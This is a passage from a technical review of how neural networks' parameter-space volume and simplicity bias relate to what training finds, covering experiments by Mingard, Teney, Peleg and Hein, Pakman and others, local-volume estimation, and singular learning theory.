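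The same pattern appeared with images. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Error on new images rose with σw and the number of layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. When they replaced a quarter or half of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the gap between strongly and weakly biased networks narrowed.

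σw affects both the volumes and where SGD starts, so large initial weights might harm training for reasons unrelated to the volumes. Mingard and colleagues partly answered this objection for the seven-input problem. They predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions from P(K) and the training data, without using SGD, and the predictions matched the main trends at both values of σw. The image networks are too large for that calculation, so the evidence for them is correlational.

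### Architecture and preferred complexity

Tanh networks lose much of their simplicity bias when their weights are large, but Mingard and colleagues found that ReLU networks hardly change. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) examined many more architectures and concluded that each is biased toward a particular level of complexity, which need not be low.

Most of their random networks took two numbers between -1 and 1 as input and returned one number. Evaluating such a network on a grid of points gives a grayscale image, which is smooth for a simple function and looks like static for a very complex one. They measured each function's complexity by the frequencies of the waves that add up to it, the order of the polynomials that add up to it, and how well Lempel–Ziv compression shrinks it. The three measures agreed closely.

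Virtually all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, at depths from one to six layers and with weights up to ten times the usual size. Doubling the weights and threshold of a ReLU unit doubles its output, so larger weights mostly stretch the function without adding detail. In networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian (bell-shaped) units, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. The table lists the effects of the main components.

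| Effect on complexity | Components |
|---|---|
| Lowers it | ReLU and similar units; small weights; layer normalization (rescaling a layer's signals to a standard mean and spread); residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) |
| No effect | Number of units per layer; size of the threshold terms |
| Raises it | Other kinds of unit; large weights; more layers; multiplying internal signals together |

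Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Its output is a sum of sine waves, and its parameters set the strength and position of each wave. With random parameters, the output looks like white noise. SGD can train this network, but Teney and colleagues found it practically useless. They suggest that ReLU units, layer normalization and residual connections became popular partly because they produce a bias toward simple functions.

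How simple a random network looks depends on the inputs and on the measure, so their result for ReLU networks need not conflict with the nearly flat P(K) that Mingard and colleagues measured. A flat P(K) means that many random networks compute complex functions, but Mingard and colleagues recorded a yes-or-no answer at the 128 corners of a seven-dimensional cube, where neighboring inputs are far apart. The ReLU result comes from a continuous output over a square.

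Teney and colleagues then trained networks on tasks where the usual simplicity bias might hurt. In one, the label depended on the remainder when the sum of several integers was divided by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the more often the correct answer changes as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned only the version with 10. With 7 and 4, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units learned all three versions once the researchers tuned a multiplier that biased them toward more complex functions. In this task the right function was complex, and the simplicity bias favored wrong functions that fit the data.

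In a second task, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of color, and both the digit and the color predicted the label in the training data. Recognizing the color takes a much simpler function than recognizing the digit. Networks with a low preferred complexity relied on the color. As the multiplier rose, they relied more on the digit, but past a certain point accuracy on the digit fell again. If the developer wanted a digit reader, the color rule is a bad model that fits the training data, and a stronger simplicity bias made it more likely.

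### Learning a different bias

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) looked for ordinary tasks on which a different bias would work better. An algorithm designed the network's activation function, which was represented by the heights of about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with this function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data. Each round used new starting weights and a new split of the data so that the function would not suit only one network.

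On four standard image classification datasets, the learned activation functions gave almost no improvement over ReLU. Starting the search from ReLU led to a smoothed version very similar to GELU, which many modern networks already use. A search that started from a flat line produced wavelike curves that worked about as well.

The results changed when the networks had to predict the class of the same images as a number on a continuous scale, so that an image of a 7 should give an output near 7. Learned curves now clearly beat ReLU, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 collections of tabular data, such as credit records and house prices, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned curves closed the gap. On arithmetic tasks that show "grokking", in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new inputs,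 suitable curves eliminated the delay.

The search selected for accuracy, not complexity, so the learned activation functions may also have helped in ways unrelated to complexity. On one image collection, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions had different accuracy at the same measured complexity. Still, the results make it hard to treat simplicity as a general guide to which models that fit the training data are good. Simplicity worked well as a guide for classifying images and less well for tasks where a small change in the input should sometimes change the answer abruptly.

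### An attempt at replication

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried to extend *Neural Redshift* using local volume, the probability of drawing parameters near a given network's that make it behave almost the same way. If complex functions have small volumes, networks with more layers and larger weights should have smaller local volumes. EleutherAI tested random networks with one to five added layers, five kinds of unit and weights scaled by factors from about 0.3 to 3.2, using 100 random seeds for each design, and did not find the expected decline in local volume.

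Local volume did not predict learning either. The networks' local volumes generally fell when EleutherAI trained them on modular addition, but ReLU and GELU networks with similar volumes behaved differently, and more of the GELU networks grokked. The group concluded that no single number is likely to capture a network's biases.

The test measured local volume instead of complexity, so this result counts more against a simple link between the two than against the complexity measurements. *Neural Redshift* reported that complexity did not increase with depth or weight size in ReLU networks, so there was no reason to expect their volume to fall. It did report an increase for tanh networks, but with scale factors up to 50. Local volume also covers only the region around one parameter setting, while P(f) adds up every region that computes the function. Even so, using local volume as a stand-in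 for P(f) requires explaining why it missed a difference that other measures detected.

### Random transformers

Teney and colleagues tested an untrained GPT-2, an early language model built on the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. For each of 1,000 sequences, they drew new random weights, gave the model one random token (a word or piece of a word), and had it generate 100 more by always choosing the most probable next token. The sequences were relatively simple by the Lempel–Ziv measure. Replacing the model's GELU units with ReLU made the sequences simpler, and tanh or sine units made them more complex, as in the smaller networks.

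In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained models sequences of random tokens and recorded which token each model predicted next. If all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely, each would be predicted 0.002 percent of the time. In a GPT-2 style model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token made up as much as 10.2 percent of the predictions. The token varied with the random seed. Li and colleagues traced the effect to the GELU units, which push the internal signals for different inputs in a common direction, and to attention, which averages signals and strengthens the push.

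A network that gives many inputs the same answer is close to a constant function, so this preference for one token fits the general pattern of simplicity bias. The preference also depends on the network's design. In a model built like LLaMA-2, a later architecture, the most frequent token came up only 6 to 9 times in 10,000, when chance alone would give about 4 or 5.

The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a given bit string is the number of single bits whose flipping would change the answer. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that, for long enough inputs, a random transformer has sensitivity zero at many strings. With N bits, L layers and D numbers to represent each position, there are at least N^((D-1)/(2L) - 5) such strings.

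The theorem implies that a function has zero volume on long enough inputs if it has too few strings whose output stays the same no matter which single bit is flipped. PARITY, which outputs 1 if the number of 1s is even, has zero volume because every flip changes its answer. FIRST, which returns the first bit, also has zero volume because flipping that bit always changes its answer. The theorem does not exclude MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half the bits are 1, because most strings are too far from a tie for one flip to matter. PARITY and FIRST both have very short descriptions, so for transformers on long inputs, a short description does not guarantee that a function has nonzero volume.

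For a transformer with two layers and 128 numbers per position, the theorem cannot apply until the input length N is slightly above 200, because for shorter inputs its formula gives more strings than exist. The experiments used strings of 100 bits. Kövér and colleagues generated 500 random transformers with each of four starting distributions, and in all four cases the great majority of strings had a sensitivity of zero or close to it. They then trained transformers on particular functions. All those trained on FIRST and MAJORITY learned them perfectly at this length, but those trained on PARITY did not reach the right pattern of sensitivities. The success with FIRST shows that a result about very long inputs can be a poor guide to what training achieves on moderately long ones.

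### Small domains, stand-in measures and no training

Counting how often random networks compute each function works only when there are few possible inputs. There are already about a million possible 20-bit inputs, and a language model has too many to list. For larger networks, researchers measure the complexity of the outputs on a chosen set of inputs. This shows whether typical random networks are simple on that set, but not how much of parameter space any particular function occupies.

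The measures used to approximate Kolmogorov complexity agree on average but can differ on a single function. PARITY is simple by description length, since a program of a few lines can print its outputs for all strings of a given length, but it is as complex as a function can be by sensitivity. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews work on transformers that uses another measure, the length of the shortest program in RASP, a language designed to describe what transformers compute.

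Sampling random parameters also leaves out training. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) treats whether an initial bias is still visible after training as a separate question, and notes that SGD with small steps can fit the data while the network keeps much of its initial state. Li and colleagues found that traces of a model's initial token preferences survived extensive training and could be used to tell apart two models that differed only in their random seed. But a detectable trace may have little effect on what a model does. In experiments by Pakman and colleagues, networks trained with SGD did better on new data than randomly sampled networks that fit the training set, and this advantage generally shrank as the training set grew.

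## Does training pick functions in proportion to their volume?

If training preserves the bias of random networks, P_SGD(f|S) should be close to the posterior P_B(f|S) for each function f. Mingard and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training small classifiers from scratch 10,000 to a million times per experiment and counting how often training produced each function.

### A million training runs

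The main experiment used MNIST digits labeled as even or odd. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and trained on 10,000 images. After each training run, the researchers recorded the network's labels for the same 100 test images. There are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible sets of labels, and each counts as a different function. If SGD were equally likely to find each function, a million runs would almost certainly never produce the same one twice.

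Guess and check could not supply the posterior, because random parameters practically never fit 10,000 labels. Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead. Each output of a random network is a sum of contributions from the units in its last hidden layer. As the layers get wider, the outputs for any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariances depend only on the inputs, the architecture and the spread of the initial weights. If y is the list of training labels, coded as -1 and 1, the outputs on the test images then have a Gaussian distribution with

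mean = K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)^-1 y

covariance = K_EE - K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)^-1 K_SE

S stands for the training images and E for the test images, so K_ES contains the covariances between outputs on test images and those on training images. I is the identity matrix, and σ² allows for noise in the labels. Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples from this distribution and used the sign of each output as the label.

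The SGD runs and the samples from the Gaussian process posterior had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70 percent of the runs and 99.96 percent of the samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability in both cases. For the common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, and both were vastly larger than the average probability of 10^-30. The SGD networks misclassified 1.88 percent of the test images on average, and the posterior samples 1.61 percent.

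The two probabilities were also correlated in the other experiments:

| Data | Task | Training / test examples | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Sort photos of clothing into two groups | 10,000 / 100 | Fully connected and convolutional |
| IMDb | Decide whether a film review is positive | 45,000 / 50 | LSTM, which reads the words in order |
| Ionosphere | Detect structure in the upper atmosphere | 301 / 50 | Fully connected, three hidden layers |

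The correlation also held for four variants of SGD, including Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Changing the architecture could shift a function's probabilities under the posterior and under training together. On Fashion-MNIST, adding a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of the image, made a convolutional network more accurate. The most accurate function that the researchers found also became more probable under both the posterior and training.

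Mingard and colleagues give an informal explanation for the match. Training details such as step size may enlarge or shrink a function's basin of attraction, but this hardly matters if the volumes differ by a much larger factor. Such large differences arise easily in high dimensions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that a region twice as wide along each of N parameters has 2^N times the volume. Similarly, in evolution, RNA shapes that many genetic sequences produce tend to appear first, so randomly sampling sequences predicts fairly well which shapes occur in nature.

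### Where the match is looser

If this explanation is right, the match should weaken when volumes differ less. Mingard and colleagues checked this by replacing 20 percent of the MNIST training labels with random ones, which makes the posterior less concentrated on a few functions. The functions that both methods found now made up 99.3 percent of the posterior probability but only 24.3 percent of the optimizer's. Training still found nearly all the high-volume functions, but about three quarters of the runs ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior samples. The trained networks also had a higher average error, 13.4 percent compared with 5.8 percent for the posterior.

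The main experiment shows a milder version of the same discrepancy. SGD ended outside the 913 shared functions in 2.30 percent of runs, compared with only 0.04 percent of posterior samples. SGD therefore reached the less common functions nearly 60 times as often as posterior sampling did. This hardly changes the average error, but it matters for a claim that bad models almost never occur, because that claim is about rare functions.

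The functions that training finds depend partly on batch size and step size, which do not affect P_B. With Adam and a standard classification loss, the average error on MNIST was 1.13 percent for batches of 32 images, 2.20 percent for 128 and 2.67 percent for 512. Taking steps four times as large with batches of 512 reduced the error to 2.14 percent. Training matched P_B more closely with 20,000 training images than with 1,000.

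The Gaussian process is an approximation. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that it requires infinitely wide layers and so does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers for this reason, and they cite earlier work in which Gaussian processes closely approximated the volumes of functions in finite networks. That is reasonable support for the approximation of P(f), but it does not directly check the posterior after 10,000 training examples. They also approximated training with the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. The functions found this way covered only 65.8 percent of the SGD probability, so an infinitely wide network can be a poor guide to ordinary training.

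The formula also conditions on outputs close to -1 or 1, whereas guess and check accepts any parameters whose outputs have the right signs. In the one-input unit from the start of this report, the constant function has probability 3/4 if we only require b to be positive. If we require b to equal 1, that probability becomes 0.84, the chance that w is above -1. For some experiments, Mingard and colleagues used a version of the formula that conditions only on the signs, but this needs a further approximation, and the match was less close.

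### Guess and check on real images

With a small enough training set, researchers can run guess and check directly on an ordinary finite network. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) did this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They also trained networks with Pattern Search, which tries changes to the parameters and keeps those that help, without computing gradients. With few training examples, both methods generalized about as well as SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that networks can generalize without any special bias in SGD. They explain this with the volume hypothesis, the hypothesis that solutions that generalize well occupy more of parameter space than solutions that generalize badly.

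Peleg and Hein argue that the experiment by Chiang and colleagues put SGD at a disadvantage. They repeated it with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and produced 2,000 networks with each method. When the initial weights were spread evenly between -1 and 1, as in the original experiment, average accuracy on new images was 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for guess and check. With standard, smaller initial weights, SGD rose to 96.3 percent, while guess and check stayed about the same.

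The reason is that large weights produce large outputs. Once such a network classifies the training images correctly, its loss is already close to zero, so the gradients are tiny and SGD almost stops. The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check, because rescaling a ReLU layer does not change the signs of the outputs.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that guess and check had found to fit all 16 images, and further training raised the networks' accuracy in almost every case. They infer that the functions SGD usually finds occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data. These runs lasted for 60 passes through the training set, while most of Mingard and colleagues' runs stopped at the first perfect fit. The longer training probably explains some of the difference between the two groups' results, since it gives SGD time to move away from its first solution.

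Chiang and colleagues also compared networks with similar loss. To correct for the scale of the weights, they divided each network's output by the product of the sizes of its weight matrices. Random solutions with the same corrected loss were more accurate in wider networks. Peleg and Hein divided instead by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input. The result approximates the margin, which is how far an input would have to move before its label flips. With this correction, random solutions with the same loss became less accurate as the network got wider. Because the conclusion depends on the choice of scale, it is weak evidence about volume, so Peleg and Hein relied mainly on average accuracy among all networks that fit the data.

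Width hardly changed that average for random networks, or the probability that a random draw fits the data. Networks trained with SGD improved as they got wider, and their margins grew. The same pattern appeared for three architectures on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Peleg and Hein attribute the improvement to SGD because width made little difference to the random solutions.

The guess-and-check experiments used at most 32 training images, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of images. A function that assigns yes-or-no labels at random fits 32 examples about once in four billion tries. With ten classes, it fits 600 examples with probability 10^-600. Finding typical solutions for larger training sets therefore requires a method that doesn't rely on random guessing.

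### Entropy and training loss

Physicists have such methods because they often need to know how many arrangements of a material's particles have a given energy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one of them to a small network that separates points on a spiral. Zhang defines entropy as the logarithm of the volume of parameter space that gives a particular training or test result. Among networks with no training errors, those in the largest part of the volume had very high test accuracy.

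Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to four tasks, including predicting house prices and recognizing digits. For each level of training loss, they estimated how the volume was distributed over test results. At low training loss, the most common test result was generally as good as SGD's or better. Peleg and Hein found the opposite. The 2026 journal version reports that the advantage over SGD is larger in narrower networks and, in one example, disappeared at a width of 1,000 units.

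Yang and colleagues selected networks by their training loss, while guess and check accepts any network that makes no training errors. A very low loss usually requires confident answers as well as correct ones. In a bounded region of parameter space, requiring such a low loss may exclude many networks that fit the training data with small margins. Some of the disagreement could come from the different selection rules, although Zhang found high accuracy with both.

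### Counting networks by their accuracy

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement, since Peleg and Hein had used a few dozen examples and Yang and colleagues many more. They tested this with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using all ten classes. Each weight in their networks was either -1 or 1, so volume could be measured by counting weight settings. The base model had 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings.

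They wanted the density of states g(A, Q), the number of these settings with A correct answers on the training set and Q on the test set. They estimated it with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which walks at random through the possible networks:

1. Start with the guess that every pair (A, Q) has the same number of networks.
2. Flip a few weights and compute the accuracy of the new network.
3. Move to the new network with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A', Q')), where A' and Q' are its training and test results. Otherwise, stay at the old one.
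4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by a factor f, which is about 2.7 at first.

Step 3 steers the walk toward rare results. Suppose the current estimate gives one result a thousand times as many networks as another. The walk always accepts a proposed move from the common result to the rare one, but it accepts a move back only one time in a thousand. Step 4 corrects the estimates by giving larger values of g to results that the walk visits too often, so the walk accepts moves to them less often. When the walk has visited all the results about equally often, the algorithm replaces f with its square root and continues with finer corrections. It stops when f is almost exactly 1.

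Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks in parallel, each covering part of the range of accuracies, and let neighboring walks exchange networks. With 300 or 600 training images, a run took 274 to 645 hours. The most common test accuracy among the networks that fit every training image is the typical result of guess and check. The table compares this accuracy, in percent, with that of the base model trained by SGD and by gradient descent (GD), which uses the whole training set at each step.

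| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, GD | MNIST, SGD | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, GD | Fashion-MNIST, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Random solutions improved greatly as the training set grew, as expected from the guess-and-check bound. On MNIST, gradient descent's lead over them shrank from 30.2 percentage points to 16.6 and then 13.5. The accuracies of random solutions also clustered more tightly around the typical value.

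The lead did not always shrink steadily. Pakman and colleagues also tested a deeper and a wider model, which gives 12 comparisons with GD or SGD. The lead fell in all 12 between 30 and 300 images, but rose in four between 300 and 600. Three of these rises were about one point or less, well within the variation between training runs. The trend also depends on whether the lead is measured in points or as a ratio of errors. On MNIST, the base model's random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as GD with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, while the ratio to SGD's errors fell from 1.6 to 1.4.

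These results make training-set size a plausible explanation for much of the disagreement, but they don't show that the gap closes. Even with 600 images, random solutions were 5 to 14 points behind SGD. Nobody has tested a single network on training sets ranging from the few dozen images that Peleg and Hein used to one large enough for random solutions to match SGD.

The binary weights also limit what we can infer about ordinary networks. Because no weight can be zero, a binary network cannot switch off unneeded units in the way the theory of unused parameters assumes. Training differs too, because Pakman and colleagues used BinaryConnect, which updates a continuous version of each weight but uses only its sign in the network. Their largest model had about 152,000 weights, far fewer than a language model has.

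### Width and depth

If volume alone explained generalization, changing the architecture should affect random and trained networks similarly. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved results about this for matrix factorization in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*. Matrix factorization is a simplified model of a network in which the learner multiplies several parameter matrices to reproduce a target matrix from partial information about it. Width is the inner dimension of the matrices, and depth is the number of them.

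For example, suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has first row (1, 2) and a second row that begins with 3. If the second row is a multiple of the first, the missing entry must be 6, and a learner biased toward such low-rank matrices will fill it in correctly.

Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check generalizes worse as width increases, and that gradient descent does better. No one had previously proved such an advantage for a standard model. The basic reason width hurts guess and check is that each entry in a product of two random matrices is a sum with as many terms as the matrices are wide. As the number of terms grows, the entries behave more like independent Gaussians, so knowing three entries gives almost no information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues also prove that guess and check generalizes better as depth increases. A product of many random matrices tends to be close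 to low rank, so a random product that fits the known entries is more likely to have the right value for the missing one.

The experiments do not agree on either effect:

| Work | Setting | Random solutions in wider networks | Random solutions in deeper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes of images, up to 32 examples | Little change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes, binary weights, 30 to 600 examples | Slightly better in five of six comparisons | Mixed |
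| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorization | Worse | Better |
| Zhang | Spiral | Not tested | Better |

Peleg and Hein found that extra depth usually hurt networks trained with SGD as well, so they attribute that effect to the architecture rather than to training. They expect deeper networks to do better with more data. At present, a result about volume for one architecture and training-set size does not carry over to others.

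### Typical outcomes and rare functions

In the MNIST experiment with 10,000 images, training picked the common functions roughly in proportion to their volume, with errors of about a factor of ten. That would be precise enough to rule out a particular function with 10^20 times less volume than its rival, but not to determine which of two reporters is more likely if their volumes differ by a factor of five. With 16 training images, even typical outcomes were not roughly in proportion to volume, because SGD usually found functions that make up a small part of the volume consistent with the training data.

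In that small experiment, the departure from proportion helped. But with random labels mixed into the training data, training found functions with less volume and more errors than the posterior did. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) describes another harmful departure, in grokking, and compares gradient-based training to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass. On this account, the parameters get stuck in a region that fits the data but generalizes badly, although solutions that generalize occupy more volume. A developer who stopped such a run as soon as the model fit the training data perfectly would get a bad model.

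Most of the evidence in this dispute concerns average accuracy, which gives little information about rare outcomes. Suppose one training run in a thousand produces a network that is wrong on every test image. This lowers the average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In the experiments by Pakman and colleagues, the accuracy of trained networks varied by 0.4 to 10 points from run to run, so nobody would notice such a small drop. Two methods could have the same average accuracy even if one produced the bad network a million times as often.

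Two accurate networks may have learned different solutions. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks that had learned modular arithmetic, some trained with AdamW (a variant of Adam) and others sampled from high-volume regions. Both kinds solved the task. After they were trained to memorize new examples with noisy labels, the high-volume networks still scored about 95 percent on the original task, while those trained with AdamW fell to about 75 percent.

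Comparing the probability of each function, as Mingard and colleagues did, is a more direct test than comparing averages, but it works only for common functions. If a function never appears in a million runs, we can be 95 percent confident that its probability is below about 3 in a million. The posterior estimates range over hundreds of orders of magnitude, far more than training runs can check. Making the test finer by doubling the number of test images from 100 to 200 would require roughly a trillion runs for a similar comparison. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that they can only conjecture that P_SGD keeps falling in step with P_B for functions with many errors.

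The conjecture could fail without affecting any of their plots. Suppose one run in ten million gets stuck at a bad function for a reason unrelated to volume, such as an unlucky starting point. The probability of a bad outcome is then at least 10^-7, even if the total posterior probability of all bad functions is 10^-30. A million runs would most likely include no such case. The volumes themselves also change when a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model, because training no longer starts from a random draw.

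## Measuring the volume around a trained network

Counting training runs does not work for rare functions. An alternative is to take a trained network and estimate its local volume, the probability that randomly drawn parameters land in the surrounding region where networks behave almost the same way. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) presents a method for doing this with networks that have millions of parameters.

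### Finding the edge of the neighborhood

A network belongs to the neighborhood if its outputs are close enough to those of the trained network. Scherlis and Belrose measure closeness by the KL divergence, which is zero when two networks assign the same probabilities to every answer and grows as the probabilities differ more. They usually set the cutoff at 0.01 nats, roughly the difference between a prediction of 50 percent and one of 57 percent. The calculation does not need correct answers, so it works on any set of inputs.

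The estimate takes four steps:

1. Choose a random direction in parameter space.
2. Move away from the trained network in that direction and find the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff.
3. Add up the probability of the parameters between the network and that edge, giving more weight to larger distances because there is more space farther out.
4. Average the results over many directions, usually 100.

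This covers only the parameters that a straight line from the trained network can reach without crossing the cutoff. If all parameter settings counted equally, the volume for a network with d parameters would be

V = C_d × (average of r^d)

where C_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Scherlis and Belrose use the Gaussian initialization distribution instead, because the ordinary volume can be infinite. In their set of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels were blank in every test image, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without changing the outputs.

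### Underestimates by millions of orders of magnitude

Because r is raised to the power d, sampling random directions can greatly underestimate the volume. Suppose a network has a million parameters and its neighborhood is an ellipsoid that extends a distance of 1 along half of the axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume is 10^1,000,000 times that of a ball of radius 1. But a random direction has a component along every axis, and the short axes limit the distance to the edge. That distance is about 1.41 in nearly every direction, which gives an estimate of only about 10^150,500 times the volume of the ball. The average over all directions would be correct, but it depends on rare directions that no feasible sample would include.

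Large overestimates are very unlikely. Because the estimates are correct on average, the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^-m. In practice, each estimate is a lower bound, and when two versions of the method give different estimates for the same network, the larger one is more accurate.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error with importance sampling. They sample flat directions more often, then divide each result by a factor that corrects for the extra sampling. To find flat directions, they use the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already keeps for each parameter. A small average suggests that changing the parameter has little effect. To their surprise, this worked much better than using the full matrix of second derivatives on a small digit classifier with 4,810 parameters.

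They also tested a 3.4-million-parameter image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and Pythia 31M, a small language model. They found that the uncorrected method underestimates volumes by millions of orders of magnitude, and that the correction reduces this error but does not eliminate it. For the trained Pythia model, they estimated a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Nobody knows how close this is to the true value, so comparisons between networks are more informative than the number itself. They also report the uncorrected estimates, because even these comparisons could mislead if the correction works better for one network than for another.

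Pythia's local volume fell sharply early in training and then declined smoothly. Local volume is measured here as a probability under the initialization distribution, and its negative base-2 logarithm is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the network's behavior given that distribution. By this measure, the model became more complex during training.

Scherlis and Belrose tested whether bad generalization goes with small volume by training a "poisoned" version of the CIFAR-10 classifier. An extra term in its loss rewarded it for doing badly on a separate set of images while it still had to fit the ordinary training images. The poisoned network fitted the training images but did worse on new ones, and it ended with a smaller local volume than the normal network. The difference was visible even on clean training images, where both networks did well. But for much of training, the poisoned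 network had the larger volume. Its volume dropped below the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on ordinary held-out images and the loss on the separate set also diverged sharply.

### One neighborhood and all the others

The local volume of one network is only part of the total volume of a behavior. Reordering a layer's hidden units changes the parameters but not the function, so a layer of 100 distinct units has 100!, or about 10^158, equivalent arrangements. This factor mostly cancels when we compare two networks with the same architecture. But one behavior may have many more implementations that differ by more than reordering. Suppose behavior A has a single region with a volume of 10^-1000, while B has 10^50 separate regions of 10^-1020 each. A network with behavior A has the larger local volume, but B has 10^30 times the total volume. Pakman and colleagues avoided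 this problem by estimating counts over all parameter settings, but only for small binary networks.

Even total volume does not determine what training finds. For two regions A and B, Scherlis and Belrose write the odds as a product:

P(training ends in A) / P(training ends in B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

The density of a region is how many times more often training ends there than a random draw does. If A has 10^10 times the volume of B but training has 10^12 times the density in B, training ends in B 100 times as often as in A. A strict volume hypothesis requires equal densities in regions with the same training loss. Scherlis and Belrose favor a weaker one, in which the volume ratio outweighs the density ratio for suitable choices of A and B.

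The paper's experiments estimate volumes but not densities. The paper suggests measuring the volume of the region of starting points from which training leads to a given behavior. This volume would be almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behavior.

### How volume shrinks near a solution

Local volume depends on the chosen cutoff. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how the volume changes as the cutoff shrinks. A model is singular if its parameters can vary in some ways without changing the function it computes, as they can in neural networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to the region around a single trained network.

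Let V(e) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within e of the best loss in that area. For small e, in the simplest case,

V(e) ≈ c e^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and c is a constant. In some cases, the formula also includes a factor that depends on the logarithm of e. A smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly as the cutoff tightens.

Lau and colleagues give two examples with two parameters. If the loss is w1² + w2², the settings with loss below e form a disc with area πe, so λ = 1. If the loss is w1²w2⁴, it is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the settings with zero loss form a cross, and λ = 1/4. Reducing e from 10^-4 to 10^-8 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 10,000, but within the square where both parameters lie between -1 and 1, the area around the cross with loss below e shrinks by a factor of only about 10.

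For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d parameters, λ is d/2. Singular models can have a much lower λ, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of how complex a trained network is.

### The balance between fit and complexity

This scaling gives the Bayesian cost of a solution. Here, the posterior does not simply reject every network that makes an error. It weights each parameter setting by e^(-n × loss), where n is the number of training examples, the loss is the average per example, and e is now the base of natural logarithms. Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the best nearby loss, L, contribute almost nothing. The volume that matters is therefore V(1/n), which is proportional to n^-λ. The solution's total weight is about e^(-nL) × n^-λ, and the negative logarithm of that is its cost:

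cost ≈ nL + λ log n

The solution with the lower total is more probable. The first term grows much faster with n than the second, so a simple solution can be more probable than a complex one at first but less probable once there is more data. For example, suppose the simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 20, and the complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50.

| Training examples n | Cost of simple solution | Cost of complex solution | More probable |
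|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,100 + 184 = 1,284 | 1,000 + 461 = 1,461 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 11,000 + 230 = 11,230 | 10,000 + 576 = 10,576 | Complex |

The preference shifts away from the simple solution at about 31,000 examples. The odds are more than 10^76 to 1 in favor of the simple solution at 10,000 examples, and more than 10^284 to 1 against it at 100,000.

If the two solutions fit the data equally well, the nL terms cancel. The costs then differ by (λ_complex - λ_simple) log n, so

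odds of simple to complex ≈ n^(λ_complex - λ_simple)

With the same values of λ, the odds in favor of the simple solution are 10^120 to 1 at 10,000 examples and 10^150 to 1 at 100,000. More data of the same kind only strengthens this preference. To reverse it, a developer would need examples on which the two solutions differ.

Under guess and check, adding data that two functions both fit doesn't change the odds between them. Here the odds change because more data requires more precise outputs, and the region around the complex solution shrinks faster than the region around the simple one. More data of the same kind doesn't help the complex solution in either case.

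The formula leaves out the constant c, which can outweigh λ until the dataset is very large. If the complex solution's c is 10^20 times as large and its λ is greater by only 2, the simple solution becomes more probable only after 10 billion examples. Local volume at a fixed cutoff depends on both c and λ.

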